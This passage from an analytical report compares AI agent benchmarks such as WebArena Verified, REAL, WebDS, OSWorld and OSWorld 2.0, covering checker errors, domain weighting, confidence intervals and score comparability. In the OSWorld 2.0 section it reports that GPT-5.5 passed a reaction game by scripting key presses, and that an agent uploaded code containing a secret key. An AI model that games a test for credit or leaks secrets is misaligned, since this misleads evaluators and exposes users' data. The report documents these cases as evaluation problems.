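| CUGA | Yes | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | Yes | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| cotomi Act | No | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| Graduate students | | | 78.2% |

Every agent scored on both sets did better on the 179 tasks than on the full set. People often compare an agent's score on the full set with the students' 78.2% on the 179 tasks, which makes the agent look worse than it should.

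On the shared tasks, cotomi Act beat the students by 2.2 points, or four tasks. This margin is too small to show that the agent is better than they were, but three years earlier the gap was more than 60 points. The scoring may also have differed. Oyamada and colleagues had three people check every automatic verdict on their agent, because the checker was wrong fairly often, but they took the students' score from the 2023 paper.

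### A corrected release and its own checker

The original checker can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. *ActionEngine* notes that it can reject a correct answer because of its format or because the question has more than one valid answer. *ActionEngine* reviewed only the failed runs, so its review could raise the score but not lower it.

In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. This reduced wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the agent they tested. The new checker also catches some runs that the original wrongly passed. The software's documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to report some data but only opens the page where the data is.

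The corrected release no longer uses a language model as a judge. The agent submits its answer in JSON, and the software converts values such as dates and prices to a standard form before comparing them. It also examines recorded traffic between the browser and the site, so a tester can rescore an old run without restarting the sites. The sites have also become easier to install, since ServiceNow released images in February 2026 that are up to 92% smaller than the originals. The original GitLab image took up more than 100 gigabytes.

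A low score for a small model may mean that it found the right information but wrote it in the wrong format. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter model that they had trained on their own website copies. It passed 12.0% of the retrieval tasks under strict scoring and 32.3% when they ignored format errors. ServiceNow says modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, but that may hold only for the largest ones.

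The harder subset, which developers can use to save money, has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in the documentation, so two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may not be comparable.

### REAL's replicas of 11 consumer sites

WebArena could copy only the kinds of site for which open-source software existed. Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, wrote their own replicas, so they could choose sites by importance. They looked for consumer services with a lot of traffic and economic activity, and favored sites that required different kinds of interaction, such as maps, forms and payments. The 11 sites they copied are Airbnb, Amazon, DoorDash, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, OpenTable, Uber, United Airlines, Upwork and Zillow.

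This list is much closer to ordinary life than WebArena's, at least for people in the United States. It covers travel, food, housing and work, but not government services, music or video.

One of the 112 tasks is to rebook the last place the user stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars, and to message the landlord to remind them of the earlier visit. The replica keeps its data in the browser's storage. When the agent finishes, a program compares this data with a copy from before the run and checks for the expected changes. A language model grades the tasks in which the agent has to provide information.

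Garg and colleagues kept all prices, dates and messages constant, partly by using AI-generated data, and removed logins and CAPTCHAs. They also built in faults that a tester can switch on. In the Uber replica, for example, a tester can make the search for a driver fail. Live sites have such failures too, but testers can't trigger them for a particular run.

Checking the final state is not foolproof. *WAREX* chose REAL's language-model judge as more accurate than the program that inspects the stored data. That program requires exact matches, so it may reject a reasonable result that its designers hadn't anticipated.

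In the original tests, the best model completed 41.1% of the tasks with the standard setup, while people given three minutes per task completed 96.4%. Li and colleagues, who reused 36 of the tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, wrote in October 2026 that the best results were still below 50%.

### WebArena-Pro's 20 applications

*WebArena-Pro* again uses self-hosted applications and resets them before every task. Its 300 tasks cover productivity, communication, analytics, business operations, design and media, and travel. In one task, the agent must recommend a rock song to a colleague who is going through a breakup, which requires both the music player and the messaging program.

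An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro*, for ICML 2026, gave a best score of 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the November 2026 version, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 62.3%. Newer models account for only part of the increase, since Gemini 3.1 Pro itself scored 48.0% in the November version when it ran in OpenCode, a harness made for coding agents.

Scores can differ greatly between applications in the same domain. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 65.3% of the design and media tasks overall, but 77.3% of the 44 tasks centered on the YouTube counterpart and 31.4% of the 35 centered on the Spotify counterpart. The domain is evidently too broad for a user to judge from its score whether the agent can handle music.

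### WebAnything's 244 automatic copies

Xie and colleagues built a system that writes replicas of websites automatically, and by October 2026 it had produced 244 sites in 14 application domains. One AI agent explores a real website, records what happens when it clicks on things, and writes a local version. A second agent compares the copy with the evidence from the original and sends back a list of faults. Recorded language-model costs averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some model calls and all other computing costs.

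At that price, adding a domain costs almost nothing, but the copies are uneven. Xie and colleagues compared WebAnything's copies of five sites with those of WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build replicas together. WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, human judges preferred them 12 times and called the other two a tie. WebHarbor's copies worked better, passing 23 of 30 tests of functions such as searching and filling in forms, against 19 for WebAnything's. The researchers conclude that visual similarity doesn't establish that a copy has the original's functions.

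The team also reports problems in the rest of the collection. All 244 home pages returned a normal response, but two were blank, including the one for United Airlines, a site Garg and colleagues had replicated by hand. The Best Buy copy contains invented products and stores. The team looked more closely at 113 sites and found no confirmed problem with 70 of them. It did not review the other 131 further.

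The agent that built the copies was an unreliable judge of its own work. In 219 cases where it had passed a copy, the second agent passed 56, failed 139 and marked 24 as blocked at the source. The team found solid evidence of a defect in 39 of the 139 failures.

These faults may not show up in an agent's score. The system writes tasks for the functions that a copy has, so it writes none for a function it failed to reproduce. A domain can then look easier than it is on the real web.

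Automatic copying doesn't help with websites that block agents either, because the exploring agent has to visit the original first. Of 85 sites with construction records, the original blocked access for 15. A ticket seller that blocks shopping agents would probably block the exploring agent too.

Copyright may be a bigger obstacle. Xie and colleagues point out that a page being public doesn't give anyone permission to copy and distribute it. They suggest that future releases could prioritize the building method and the test procedure, and share the copied sites only as far as their licenses allow. Other testers might then have to build their own copies, and two copies of the same site made a month apart could differ in what an agent can do on them.

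## WebDS: data websites on music, sport and public policy

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions such as whether hit songs have become faster. An agent that can operate a music player may still be unable to answer them. The benchmark's 870 tasks run on websites that publish data on subjects including music, sport and public policy. The agent has to find and analyze the data, and in some tasks it must also write a report or post the result.

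### From eight interviews to 29 websites

The Stanford-led team first held eight interviews with journalists, data scientists and other experts about the data they regularly needed. The team derived two broad kinds of task from the interviews: answering an analytical question, and producing something for others to use, such as a report.

The team then drew up a list of 100 candidate websites and chose 29, using three criteria:

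- The site had to be public.
- It had to contain data and be in common use for data analysis.
- It had to present data in a way that no other chosen site did, or at most one other.

Eight interviews can suggest useful kinds of task, but they are too few to show how often analysts need music data compared with health data. The third criterion also favors variety of format over depth in any subject. Once the list included a football statistics site, a similar one would have been less likely to qualify.

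Hsu and colleagues chose the sites first and then grouped them into ten domains, whereas the Mind2Web team started with the domains. The WebDS team then wrote all the tasks by hand, aiming for a balance of difficulty and of skills. The number of tasks varies greatly from subject to subject.

### The sites for music, sport and policy

The paper's list of sites has separate entries for policy and demographics, although the results combine them.

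| Domain | Sites |
|---|---|
| Music | Tunebat, MusicBrainz, RIAA, Richard Powers |
| Sport | Understat |
| Government and public policy | CFPB, Our World in Data, Reddit |
| Demographics | WorldPop, Worldometer |

Tunebat gives the tempo and key of songs, MusicBrainz is an open database of recordings, and the RIAA is the trade association of US record companies. Understat publishes football statistics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US regulator.

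These sites are more useful to analysts than to fans. One sample task is to compute the variance in tempo among top-charting songs, whereas an entertainment task in Online-Mind2Web is to find a song on SoundCloud. The policy tasks likewise involve statistics on subjects such as literacy and public spending, not the daily work of a benefits office.

WebDS lists Reddit under public policy, which is a strange place for it. The site is WebArena's self-hosted forum, reused with new tasks. The results table has a domain called "e-commerce and forums", and Reddit is the only forum on the list, so its tasks probably count there. If some of them count under policy instead, the policy score partly measures how well an agent can post on a forum.

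The list also has 28 sites, one fewer than the stated 29. The missing site may be WebArena's shop administration pages, which are included in the setup instructions on the *WebDS* download page (Yam, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). It could also be a public transport site, since several sample tasks use transit data that none of the listed sites obviously provides.

### A question about two songs

In one task, the user likes "Slow Dancing in a Burning Room" and the Korean song "Weather and You", and wants to know which artist released more songs on average between 2022 and 2026.

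Hsu and colleagues describe every task as a chain of up to three functions. The first, f_d, takes the websites and the question and returns raw data. The second, f_a, turns the data into a result. The third, f_α, takes the result and returns an action, or no action if the user only wants an answer.

For the question about songs, the agent first has to identify the two artists. The Korean song may be harder to find, because a database could list it under its Korean title. The agent then collects each artist's releases, with their dates, from a source such as MusicBrainz. To analyze them, it removes those outside the period, counts the rest, and calculates and compares the two averages (presumably per year), which completes the task.

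Most of the difficulty is deciding what to count. A live version of an old song might be a new release, and a single might appear again on an album. In another run, an agent failed to get an artist's release count from MusicBrainz and gave a total from Wikipedia instead. This was wrong because the Wikipedia total included only unique releases, while the question was about all of them. Knowing a lot about the artist would not have prevented this mistake.

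Other tasks do include an action. One asks the agent to calculate the average number of people who fell ill in a given period, using a file from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and to post the result on the forum.

WebDS sorts tasks by difficulty based on four features: combining several sources, using data such as images, taking an action, and using a tool such as a Python script. An easy task has none of these features and a medium task has one. A hard task has at least two, or involves more than one website. There are 247 easy tasks, 275 medium ones and 348 hard ones.

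### Live sites, copies and held-out tasks

WebDS has two tracks, according to the project's website, *WebDS* (2026). In the live track, agents use the real sites. In the other, they use copies in Docker containers, as in WebArena. The team made many of the copies by scraping, which means downloading a site's pages automatically.

Data websites are much easier to copy than banking or streaming sites, because most of what they offer is in public pages and files. Scraping may still miss some functions, such as a search that runs on the owner's server.

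The choice of track can affect the correct answer. Worldometer updates its population estimates continually, so an agent on the live site could report the latest figure and fail because the stored answer is older.

Hsu and colleagues also hold back some tasks because developers could tune their agents to the public ones. The download page has files for all 870 tasks, so holding tasks back can only help if they are outside that release.

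### Scores from 1% to 22%

The best agent in the main comparison, Browser Use running Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, completed 13.2% of the tasks. Browser Use with GPT-4o completed 12.9%, about three tasks fewer. With the newer GPT-5.1, the success rate reached 22.2%. People completed about 90%.

The human figure covers only tasks with reference answers, so comparing it with the agents' overall scores is not quite fair. On question-answering tasks, which have reference answers, Browser Use still scored far below the human figure, with 15.8% using Qwen and 13.7% using GPT-4o.

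GPT-4o completed only 1.0% of the tasks in the simple agent framework from WebArena, but 12.9% in Browser Use. Hsu and colleagues had modified Browser Use to recognize every link on a page, and had added functions for reading data files and analyzing them in Python. An agent without such functions may have to read a large table as text and calculate statistics without running code. Much of the difference between the scores could therefore come from the tools.

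Hsu and colleagues contrast these results with Browser Use's score of more than 80% on WebVoyager. That comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because *Emergence WebVoyager* measured 68.6% for Operator, while OpenAI had reported 87%.

WebDS also gives each run a score from 1 to 5, assigned by a judge based on GPT-4o that reads a summary of the whole run. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed with three computer science students 88% of the time. However, most runs went badly, and no agent averaged more than 2.17, so a judge that gave low marks to nearly everything might also have agreed with the students often. GPT-4o averaged higher than Qwen, 2.17 to 2.04, although it completed slightly fewer tasks.

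The leaderboard on the project's website lists only ten agents, the same number as the paper, so it is little help in judging the models of late 2026. Results from a newer benchmark suggest that those models would do far better. *DSAgentBench*, from August 2026, has 275 data science tasks that agents carry out on real computers with notebooks, databases and browsers. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which is no longer among the strongest models, completed 56.7% of them. The tasks and tools differ from those in WebDS, so 56.7% is not an estimate of Claude's score there, but the 13% is now a better measure of the agents of 2025 than of how hard data science is for AI.

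### How uncertain the domain scores are

WebDS is still useful for studying what a domain score means, because Hsu and colleagues break the results down by subject. The task counts in this table are estimates.

| Domain | Estimated tasks | Browser Use, GPT-4o | Browser Use, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and climate | 29 | 34.5% | 27.6% |
| Economics and markets | 101 | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Tourism, trade and airlines | 83 | 18.1% | 14.5% |
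| Sports | 17 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Health | 81 | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| E-commerce and forums | 45 | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Scientific research | 113 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Demographics and policy | 257 | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Music | 104 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Higher education | 25 | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The estimates come from working backward from the percentages. In energy and climate, three agents scored 20.7%, 27.6% and 34.5%, which correspond to 6, 8 and 10 successes out of 29. No smaller number of tasks gives all three percentages. Doing the same for every domain gives a total of 855 tasks, close to the actual 870. It also gives overall scores of 13.0% for GPT-4o and 13.2% for Qwen, almost exactly the reported ones.

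The paper's chart of the task mix doesn't match these estimates. Demographics and policy makes up 22.4% of the tasks in the chart, or about 195. But two agents scored 0.4% in that domain, which is less than the 0.5% that one success out of 195 would give. The chart and the results table must group the tasks differently.

GPT-4o succeeded on 10 of 29 tasks in energy and climate, which gives a Wilson interval of 20% to 53% for its success rate. In demographics and policy it succeeded on 21 of 257, which gives an interval of 5% to 12%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

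Most other comparisons are much weaker. Music's interval is 3% to 13%, so we can't tell from the data whether music or policy was harder for this agent. Sports had three successes in 17 tasks, which gives an interval of 6% to 41%, so its score could be among the best or worst in the table.

Even these intervals are too narrow for sports websites in general, because all the sports tasks probably depend on Understat, the only sports site on the list. With the correction for clustered tasks used for Online-Mind2Web, and the same illustrative correlation of 0.1, the 17 sports tasks are equivalent to six or seven independent ones. The 113 scientific research tasks, if they all use arXiv, are equivalent to only about nine. Adding more questions about the same site provides very little extra information about how well agents handle the subject. Across the whole benchmark, the 870 tasks on 29 sites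 are equivalent to about 223 independent ones, compared with 56 for WebArena.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data work for businesses, dealt with a similar problem. Many of its tasks share a scenario with others, so it calculated uncertainty from the 146 scenarios instead of the individual tasks, which gave a margin of about eight points either way on an agent's overall success rate. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in three of the five domains, GPT-6 Astra in forecasting and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in compliance. If the scenarios were spread evenly, each domain would have about 29 and a margin of roughly 18 points, so the leader in a domain could easily change with a different set of scenarios.

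### What happens under other weights

The reported WebDS score counts every task equally, which gives demographics and policy about 30% of the weight and energy and climate about 3%. Since Hsu and colleagues publish the domain scores, anyone can recalculate the headline score with other weights. With ten domains weighted equally, GPT-4o's score is

(34.5 + 20.8 + 18.1 + 17.6 + 16.0 + 13.3 + 12.4 + 8.2 + 6.7 + 4.0) / 10 = 15.2

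The next table compares this with two other choices of weight.

| Weights | Browser Use, GPT-4o | Browser Use, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equal, as reported | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| Ten domains equal | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Only music, sports, and demographics and policy, equally | 10.8% | 12.3% |

Both agents score higher when the domains count equally, because policy and music, the two largest domains in which they did badly, count for less. GPT-4o also goes from slightly behind the other agent to one point ahead.

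That reversal depends on a single domain, e-commerce and forums. GPT-4o completed about six of its 45 tasks and Qwen about one, and some of that difference probably comes from tasks on a copied message board. Without this domain, and with the other nine counted equally, Qwen would again look better at data science, by 15.5% to 15.4%.

Equal weighting also makes the score less precise. Sports and energy together have about 5% of the tasks but get 20% of the weight, and one extra success in energy raises the average as much as nine extra successes in policy. For GPT-4o, the margin of error grows from about 2.2 points to about 3.2. Neither the original 0.3-point lead nor the new 1.0-point lead is good evidence that one model is better.

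Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a paired test would compare them more precisely. It would count only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed, so it requires each agent's result on every task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, could not run this test on other benchmarks because their task-by-task results were not published. It notes that a paired test might have separated more of the agents. The domain percentages in WebDS don't allow a paired test either, because they don't show which tasks each agent completed.

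A music magazine choosing an agent would care about the music scores, 6.7% and 8.7%, and very little about either average. A think tank might care most about policy and economics, and Qwen did slightly better in both.

### Whether policy is hard or its questions are

GPT-4o completed 8.2% of the demographics and policy tasks and 34.5% of the energy and climate tasks. The two domains differ in more than their subject, so the lower score is not enough to conclude that the agent is bad at public policy.

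The success rate varied widely with the kind of question. The same agent completed 18.1% of tasks that used text, 9.4% of those that used structured data such as tables, 8.0% of those that required tools and 6.6% of those that involved several websites. It would probably score about as low on a domain made up mostly of large tables and calculations as it did on policy, whatever the tables were about.

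Difficulty alone could explain the whole gap. GPT-4o completed 21.9% of the easy tasks, 7.0% of the medium ones and 11.2% of the hard ones. The interval for policy includes the rates for medium and hard tasks, and the interval for energy and climate includes the rate for easy tasks. If nearly all the energy and climate tasks were easy and very few of the policy tasks were, the scores could differ this much without the subject having any effect. That split would be extreme, and the gap may come from a mixture of difficulty, subject and the design of particular sites.

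*AutoData* (2025) offers some evidence that the subject makes less difference when the kind of task stays the same. Its benchmark tests how well programs and people collect academic, stock market and sports data from the web. Scores are F1, which combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of all correct items that were collected.

| | Academic | Stock market | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
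| People | 85.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 |
| Cline, a coding agent | 83.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 |

Cline scored within 2.5 points of people in every subject, and both had the most trouble collecting academic data. These results don't suggest that AI agents are especially weak on sport. But collecting records is only the first step of a WebDS task, and the subject may matter more when the agent has to interpret the records.

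The WebDS team's review of more than 750 failed runs also points to causes that can occur in any domain. In 40.2% of the failures, the agent had reached the right information but misread it, left part of it out or added something false. In another 28.8%, it misunderstood the request, for example by describing a general trend when the user wanted a number. Navigation and interface problems accounted for only 6.5%, which weakens the paper's suggestion elsewhere that agents are limited mainly by how they interact with the interface.

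Avoiding some mistakes does require knowledge of the subject. One agent looking for the American Public Transportation Association went to the American Physical Therapy Association, which has the same initials. Someone who worked in transport policy would have noticed the mistake immediately.

A tester could separate the effect of the subject from that of the question type by comparing policy and energy tasks that have the same labels, such as single-source questions about tables. The public task files include metadata, so a team that ran an agent on all 870 tasks could make this comparison. The comparison would need several sites in each domain, because otherwise an agent's trouble with a confusing menu on Our World in Data could be mistaken for a weakness in public policy.

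For the more open-ended tasks, a high score might not show that an agent understands policy. In one task, the agent must work out whether there is an optimal level of healthcare spending for life expectancy, then write a brief for a think tank and a separate mathematical analysis. An agent can download the figures, remove the outliers, fit a curve and find its highest point. A policy analyst would also ask whether people in countries that spend more live longer because of the spending or because those countries are richer in other ways. If the judge rewards a well-presented curve, an agent could pass and still give the think tank bad advice.

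## OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0: from common desktop programs to long workflows

A policy analyst who has downloaded spending figures from a website will probably open them in a spreadsheet program, which a web agent can't use. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended testing to the whole desktop. It gave agents a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, and 369 tasks that involve files, ordinary programs and the web. The benchmark became the usual measure of computer use. When the best agents had little room left to improve on it, the same laboratory at the University of Hong Kong built *OSWorld 2.0*, which is much harder and covers different software and fields of work.

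### Eight programs and 369 tasks

The OSWorld team built most of the tasks around eight programs: the browser Chrome, the media player VLC, the email program Thunderbird, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and LibreOffice's programs for spreadsheets, documents and slides. It chose them because they were easy to obtain, had strong user communities and differed from one another. Most are open source, which also makes it easier to write programs that check the agent's work. Most offices use Microsoft's programs instead. The team adapted 43 tasks for Windows, but testers have to activate the licensed software themselves.

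Nine computer science students searched help forums, how-to sites, video tutorials and online courses for tasks, using views and votes to judge which problems were popular and useful. These counts are better evidence of demand than a research team's own browser history, but they overrepresent tasks people find difficult, because people rarely ask for help with easy ones such as opening an email.

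The students found few examples that needed several programs at once, so they made up most of those tasks. They took another 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks, including Mind2Web. They also kept 30 impossible requests, such as one for a feature that a program doesn't have. An agent passes these by declaring the task infeasible.

The results group the tasks by program. The task counts in this table are calculated from the human success rates (71.79%, for example, is 84 out of 117) and add up to 369.

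| Group | Software | Tasks | GPT-4, 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | LibreOffice | 117 | 3.6% | 71.8% |
| Workflow | Several programs | 101 | 3.0% | 73.3% |
| Daily | Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird | 78 | 25.6% | 70.5% |
| Professional | VS Code, GIMP | 49 | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| Operating system | Terminal, files, settings | 24 | 20.8% | 75.0% |
| **All** | | **369** | **12.2%** | **72.4%** |

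GPT-4, the best model at the time, did far worse in the two largest groups than in the other three, while people did about equally well in all five. The groups are based on programs, so they indicate little about the tasks' subject matter.

### The corrected release and the human score

Some OSWorld tasks depend on public websites, so they broke over time much as live web tasks do. Others had faulty checkers from the start. By July 2025 outside users had reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of repairs by roughly ten people. For example, they replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek because SeatGeek had strong bot protection. They had also marked changing the background of VS Code as impossible, but found that an agent could do it by installing an extension.

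The best system at that point completed 60.8% of the corrected tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026, above the human score. By June, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, all taken from the laboratories' own documents.

The human score of 72.4% is a low standard for comparison. It comes from computer science students who had never used the software and who attempted the 2024 version of the tasks. Errors in tasks or checkers that the team has since repaired probably caused some of their failures, so the same students might do better on the corrected release.

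XLANG Lab says it mainly repaired checkers and changed instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and found that the July update had changed most of the instructions, and that another 10% had changed since. It also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. Some of these errors make a task impossible, but others let a bad result pass, so an agent could score above 90%. Even so, a score of 85% leaves little room for meaningful improvement.

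Eight *OSWorld* tasks use Google Drive and often fail to start, so the maintainers let testers leave them out, according to the benchmark's website. Scores may therefore be based on either 369 or 361 tasks. An agent that completed 307 tasks but none of those eight would score 83.2% out of 369 and 85.0% out of 361. That difference is larger than the gap between the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

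Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. For instance, an agent can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python and barely use LibreOffice. The user gets the same spreadsheet either way, but these shortcuts make a high score on office tasks weaker evidence that the agent can operate an unfamiliar program without convenient scripting tools.

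Most tasks are also short. The students took a median of about two minutes per task, and Epoch AI cites an analysis in which most tasks needed fewer than ten actions. An agent that can complete a short task like adding page numbers to a report may still be unable to produce the whole report.

### 108 long tasks and 31 self-hosted services

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026, has 108 tasks. Two annotators per task estimated how long it would take a skilled person, and the median was about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 actions on average, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 253 actions, compared with 46 in *MyPCBench*.

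OSWorld 2.0 covers a much wider range of software than OSWorld. Besides LibreOffice and GIMP, it includes programs for editing video, writing sheet music, designing machine parts and marking up medical scans. The team also built its own versions of web services, including MailHub for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and StreamView for YouTube. It changed the names partly to keep agents from going to the real sites.

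The paper reports 31 services. Its appendix describes 48, but a separate count of what the tasks require includes 32, so 31 probably refers to services that at least one task needs. These include two for event booking, one for vaccine appointments and one for visa applications, each required by a single task. Of the 56 programs and services in that count, 30 appear in only one task. The benchmark therefore covers many kinds of software but can't measure how well an agent handles most of them.

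Because the team controls the services, it can change them while the agent is working. In one task, a manager sends a message raising a budget limit after the agent has started filling in a purchase order. In some tasks, the agent can also ask questions of a simulated user, a language model given only certain facts about the task.

### Why the team wrote most tasks itself

For short tasks, the original team could rely on forum posts and tutorials. Complete professional workflows are much harder to find in public, because they often involve private data and internal software. The new team tried four sources:

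- **Its own annotators** produced about 90% of the final tasks. They learned a field from tutorials and manuals, tried the software, and drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own work.
- **Interviews with practitioners** produced good ideas, but were too expensive to conduct in large numbers.
- **Questionnaires** were quick to send out. However, respondents had trouble judging how complex a task should be, and they rarely answered follow-up questions about missing details.
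- **Proposals from a language model** were plentiful but often joined unrelated steps together, came with unrealistic files, or left ways to earn credit without doing the work.

The annotators' main advantage seems to have been persistence. They worked on each task until it had everything a usable task needs: realistic files, a working environment and a checker that accepts every valid solution. A busy accountant filling in a questionnaire has no reason to do that work.

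The drawback of this method is that the tasks depend on what a small group of researchers already knew or could learn. The core contributors, who each wrote at least five tasks, all belonged to XLANG Lab. Several of the published examples come from university life, such as scheduling project presentations, requesting a visiting scholar's visa document and claiming expenses for an AI conference. Xu and colleagues objected that WebArena reflected the interests of computer science academics, and the same objection applies here, though less strongly.

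### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and accommodation. The agent starts with a policy document and three web services open: email, a bank account and the expense system.

The agent first reads the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (such as 10120 for conference airfare). It then looks through the user's email for receipts. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to use the total, $2,353.99. The claim form also requires an employee number and a cost center, which appear only in a report the user submitted earlier.

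Next the agent filters the bank records for travel and finds two flights and two Airbnb stays to compare with the receipts. At step 274 it runs a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. It starts the new claim at step 290, enters five expense lines, attaches the documents and submits the claim at step 492.

The agent entered some details of the daily allowance incorrectly and left a few images out of the attachments, so it earned a partial score of 0.76 and a binary completion score of 0. A finance department might return the claim for correction, and the agent would still have saved the user a lot of work. But if nobody noticed the allowance errors, the university might pay the wrong amount.

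### The same tasks by field and by wages

*OSWorld 2.0* sorts its tasks in two ways. The first is by professional domain, with seven domains divided into 21 subcategories. Research and education, together with creative production, make up more than 40% of the tasks. The rest cover areas such as engineering and computing, business and finance, personal services and administration.

The second uses occupations and wages. The team wrote rules, with help from GPT-5.5, that match words and programs in each task to a family of occupations, and linked each family to a major SOC group. It then used total wages as a rough measure of economic value. Document preparation has the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%.

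As with the concert ticket, the label depends on how the designer sorts tasks. The expense claim could count as administration, finance or document work, and the team acknowledges that generic formatting and file-management tasks could reasonably belong to several occupation families.

The team applied the occupational labels to tasks that its annotators had already proposed, so the wage figures describe the collection but did not determine how the tasks were selected. A large share for document preparation may simply mean that many tasks in other fields produce documents.

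OSWorld 2.0 reports scores by task length and type of challenge but does not compare its seven domains. Scores for each domain would be very imprecise anyway, because the domains average only about 15 tasks each.

The closest result to a creative production score covers 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models. GPT-5.5 earned a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks (47.0% versus 44.0%) but completed only two, while Claude completed four. Even within this one type of work, the agents' ranking depends on whether partial completion counts.

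### How a partial score of 55% becomes 21%

Tasks have an average of about 27 scoring checkpoints. The team uses binary completion as its main measure and also reports the partial score. In the launch results below, agents could take up to 500 steps and perform several actions per step.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
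| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were not near misses like the expense claim. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the other 79.4% of tasks contribute the remaining 34.2 points, which gives an average of 34.2 / 79.4 on those tasks.

Binary completion is demanding because an agent must pass every checkpoint. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints with the same probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task would be p²⁷. It would complete only 25% of tasks if p were 95%, and would need a p of about 97.5% to complete half. Real checkpoints tend to pass or fail together, because one mistake can spoil several results and some tasks are easier throughout. Without this correlation, an agent that earned about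 55% of the credit would complete almost no tasks.

Neither score includes every kind of harm. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project with a secret key that it should have removed. The team checks for such side effects on some tasks but reports them separately. The checkpoints are also based on the final result, so an agent can earn credit for a shortcut. One browser game was meant to test reactions to a moving screen, but GPT-5.5 passed it by adding a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

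A full run with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, which discourages testers from repeating it. Opus 4.8 completed only about 22 tasks, and the interval for its success rate runs from 14% to 29%, so the launch results don't establish that it is better than Opus 4.7.

### Newer scores and why they are hard to compare

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, and Sol about 75. TechRadar lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%.

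GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is almost identical to the human score on the original OSWorld, but the two are probably not comparable. The human score is the share of short tasks that people completed. According to Steel.dev, Sol's 65.7% is a partial score on long tasks, and Astra's presumably is too.

The figures for completed tasks are lower but have risen quickly. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on September 1, at 41.7%, about twice the best result at launch little more than two months earlier.

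The test conditions also differ. Steel.dev lists three partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported 62.6% at the model's launch, and Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, measured 62.7% in its own run. Sol completed 27.3% of the tasks in Snorkel's run. The third score, 65.7%, came later, from an August subset of tasks that can run offline. Astra's score is ten points higher than Sol's launch score, but OpenAI's own comparison gives an improvement of 6.9 points.

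Step limits can make a much larger difference. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and one action per step. The model scored 49.1% in the original study, with a limit of 500 steps. It averages more than 300 steps per task, so the 150-step limit stops it before it can finish many tasks.

To prevent the confusion that surrounded the first OSWorld, the maintainers give every release of the tasks, websites and software a permanent label, publish corrections as a new release, and advise against comparing scores across releases. This helps only if people report the label with the score. Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by charting only completed tasks under the 500-step limit.

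### New software or longer tasks?

GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of the tasks in the corrected OSWorld and 13.0% in OSWorld 2.0. The newer tasks are longer, but they also involve different software and subjects, so the drop does not show that agents are weak in the new fields. The results grouped by estimated human time help separate the effect of task length from the effect of the new software and subjects.

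| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
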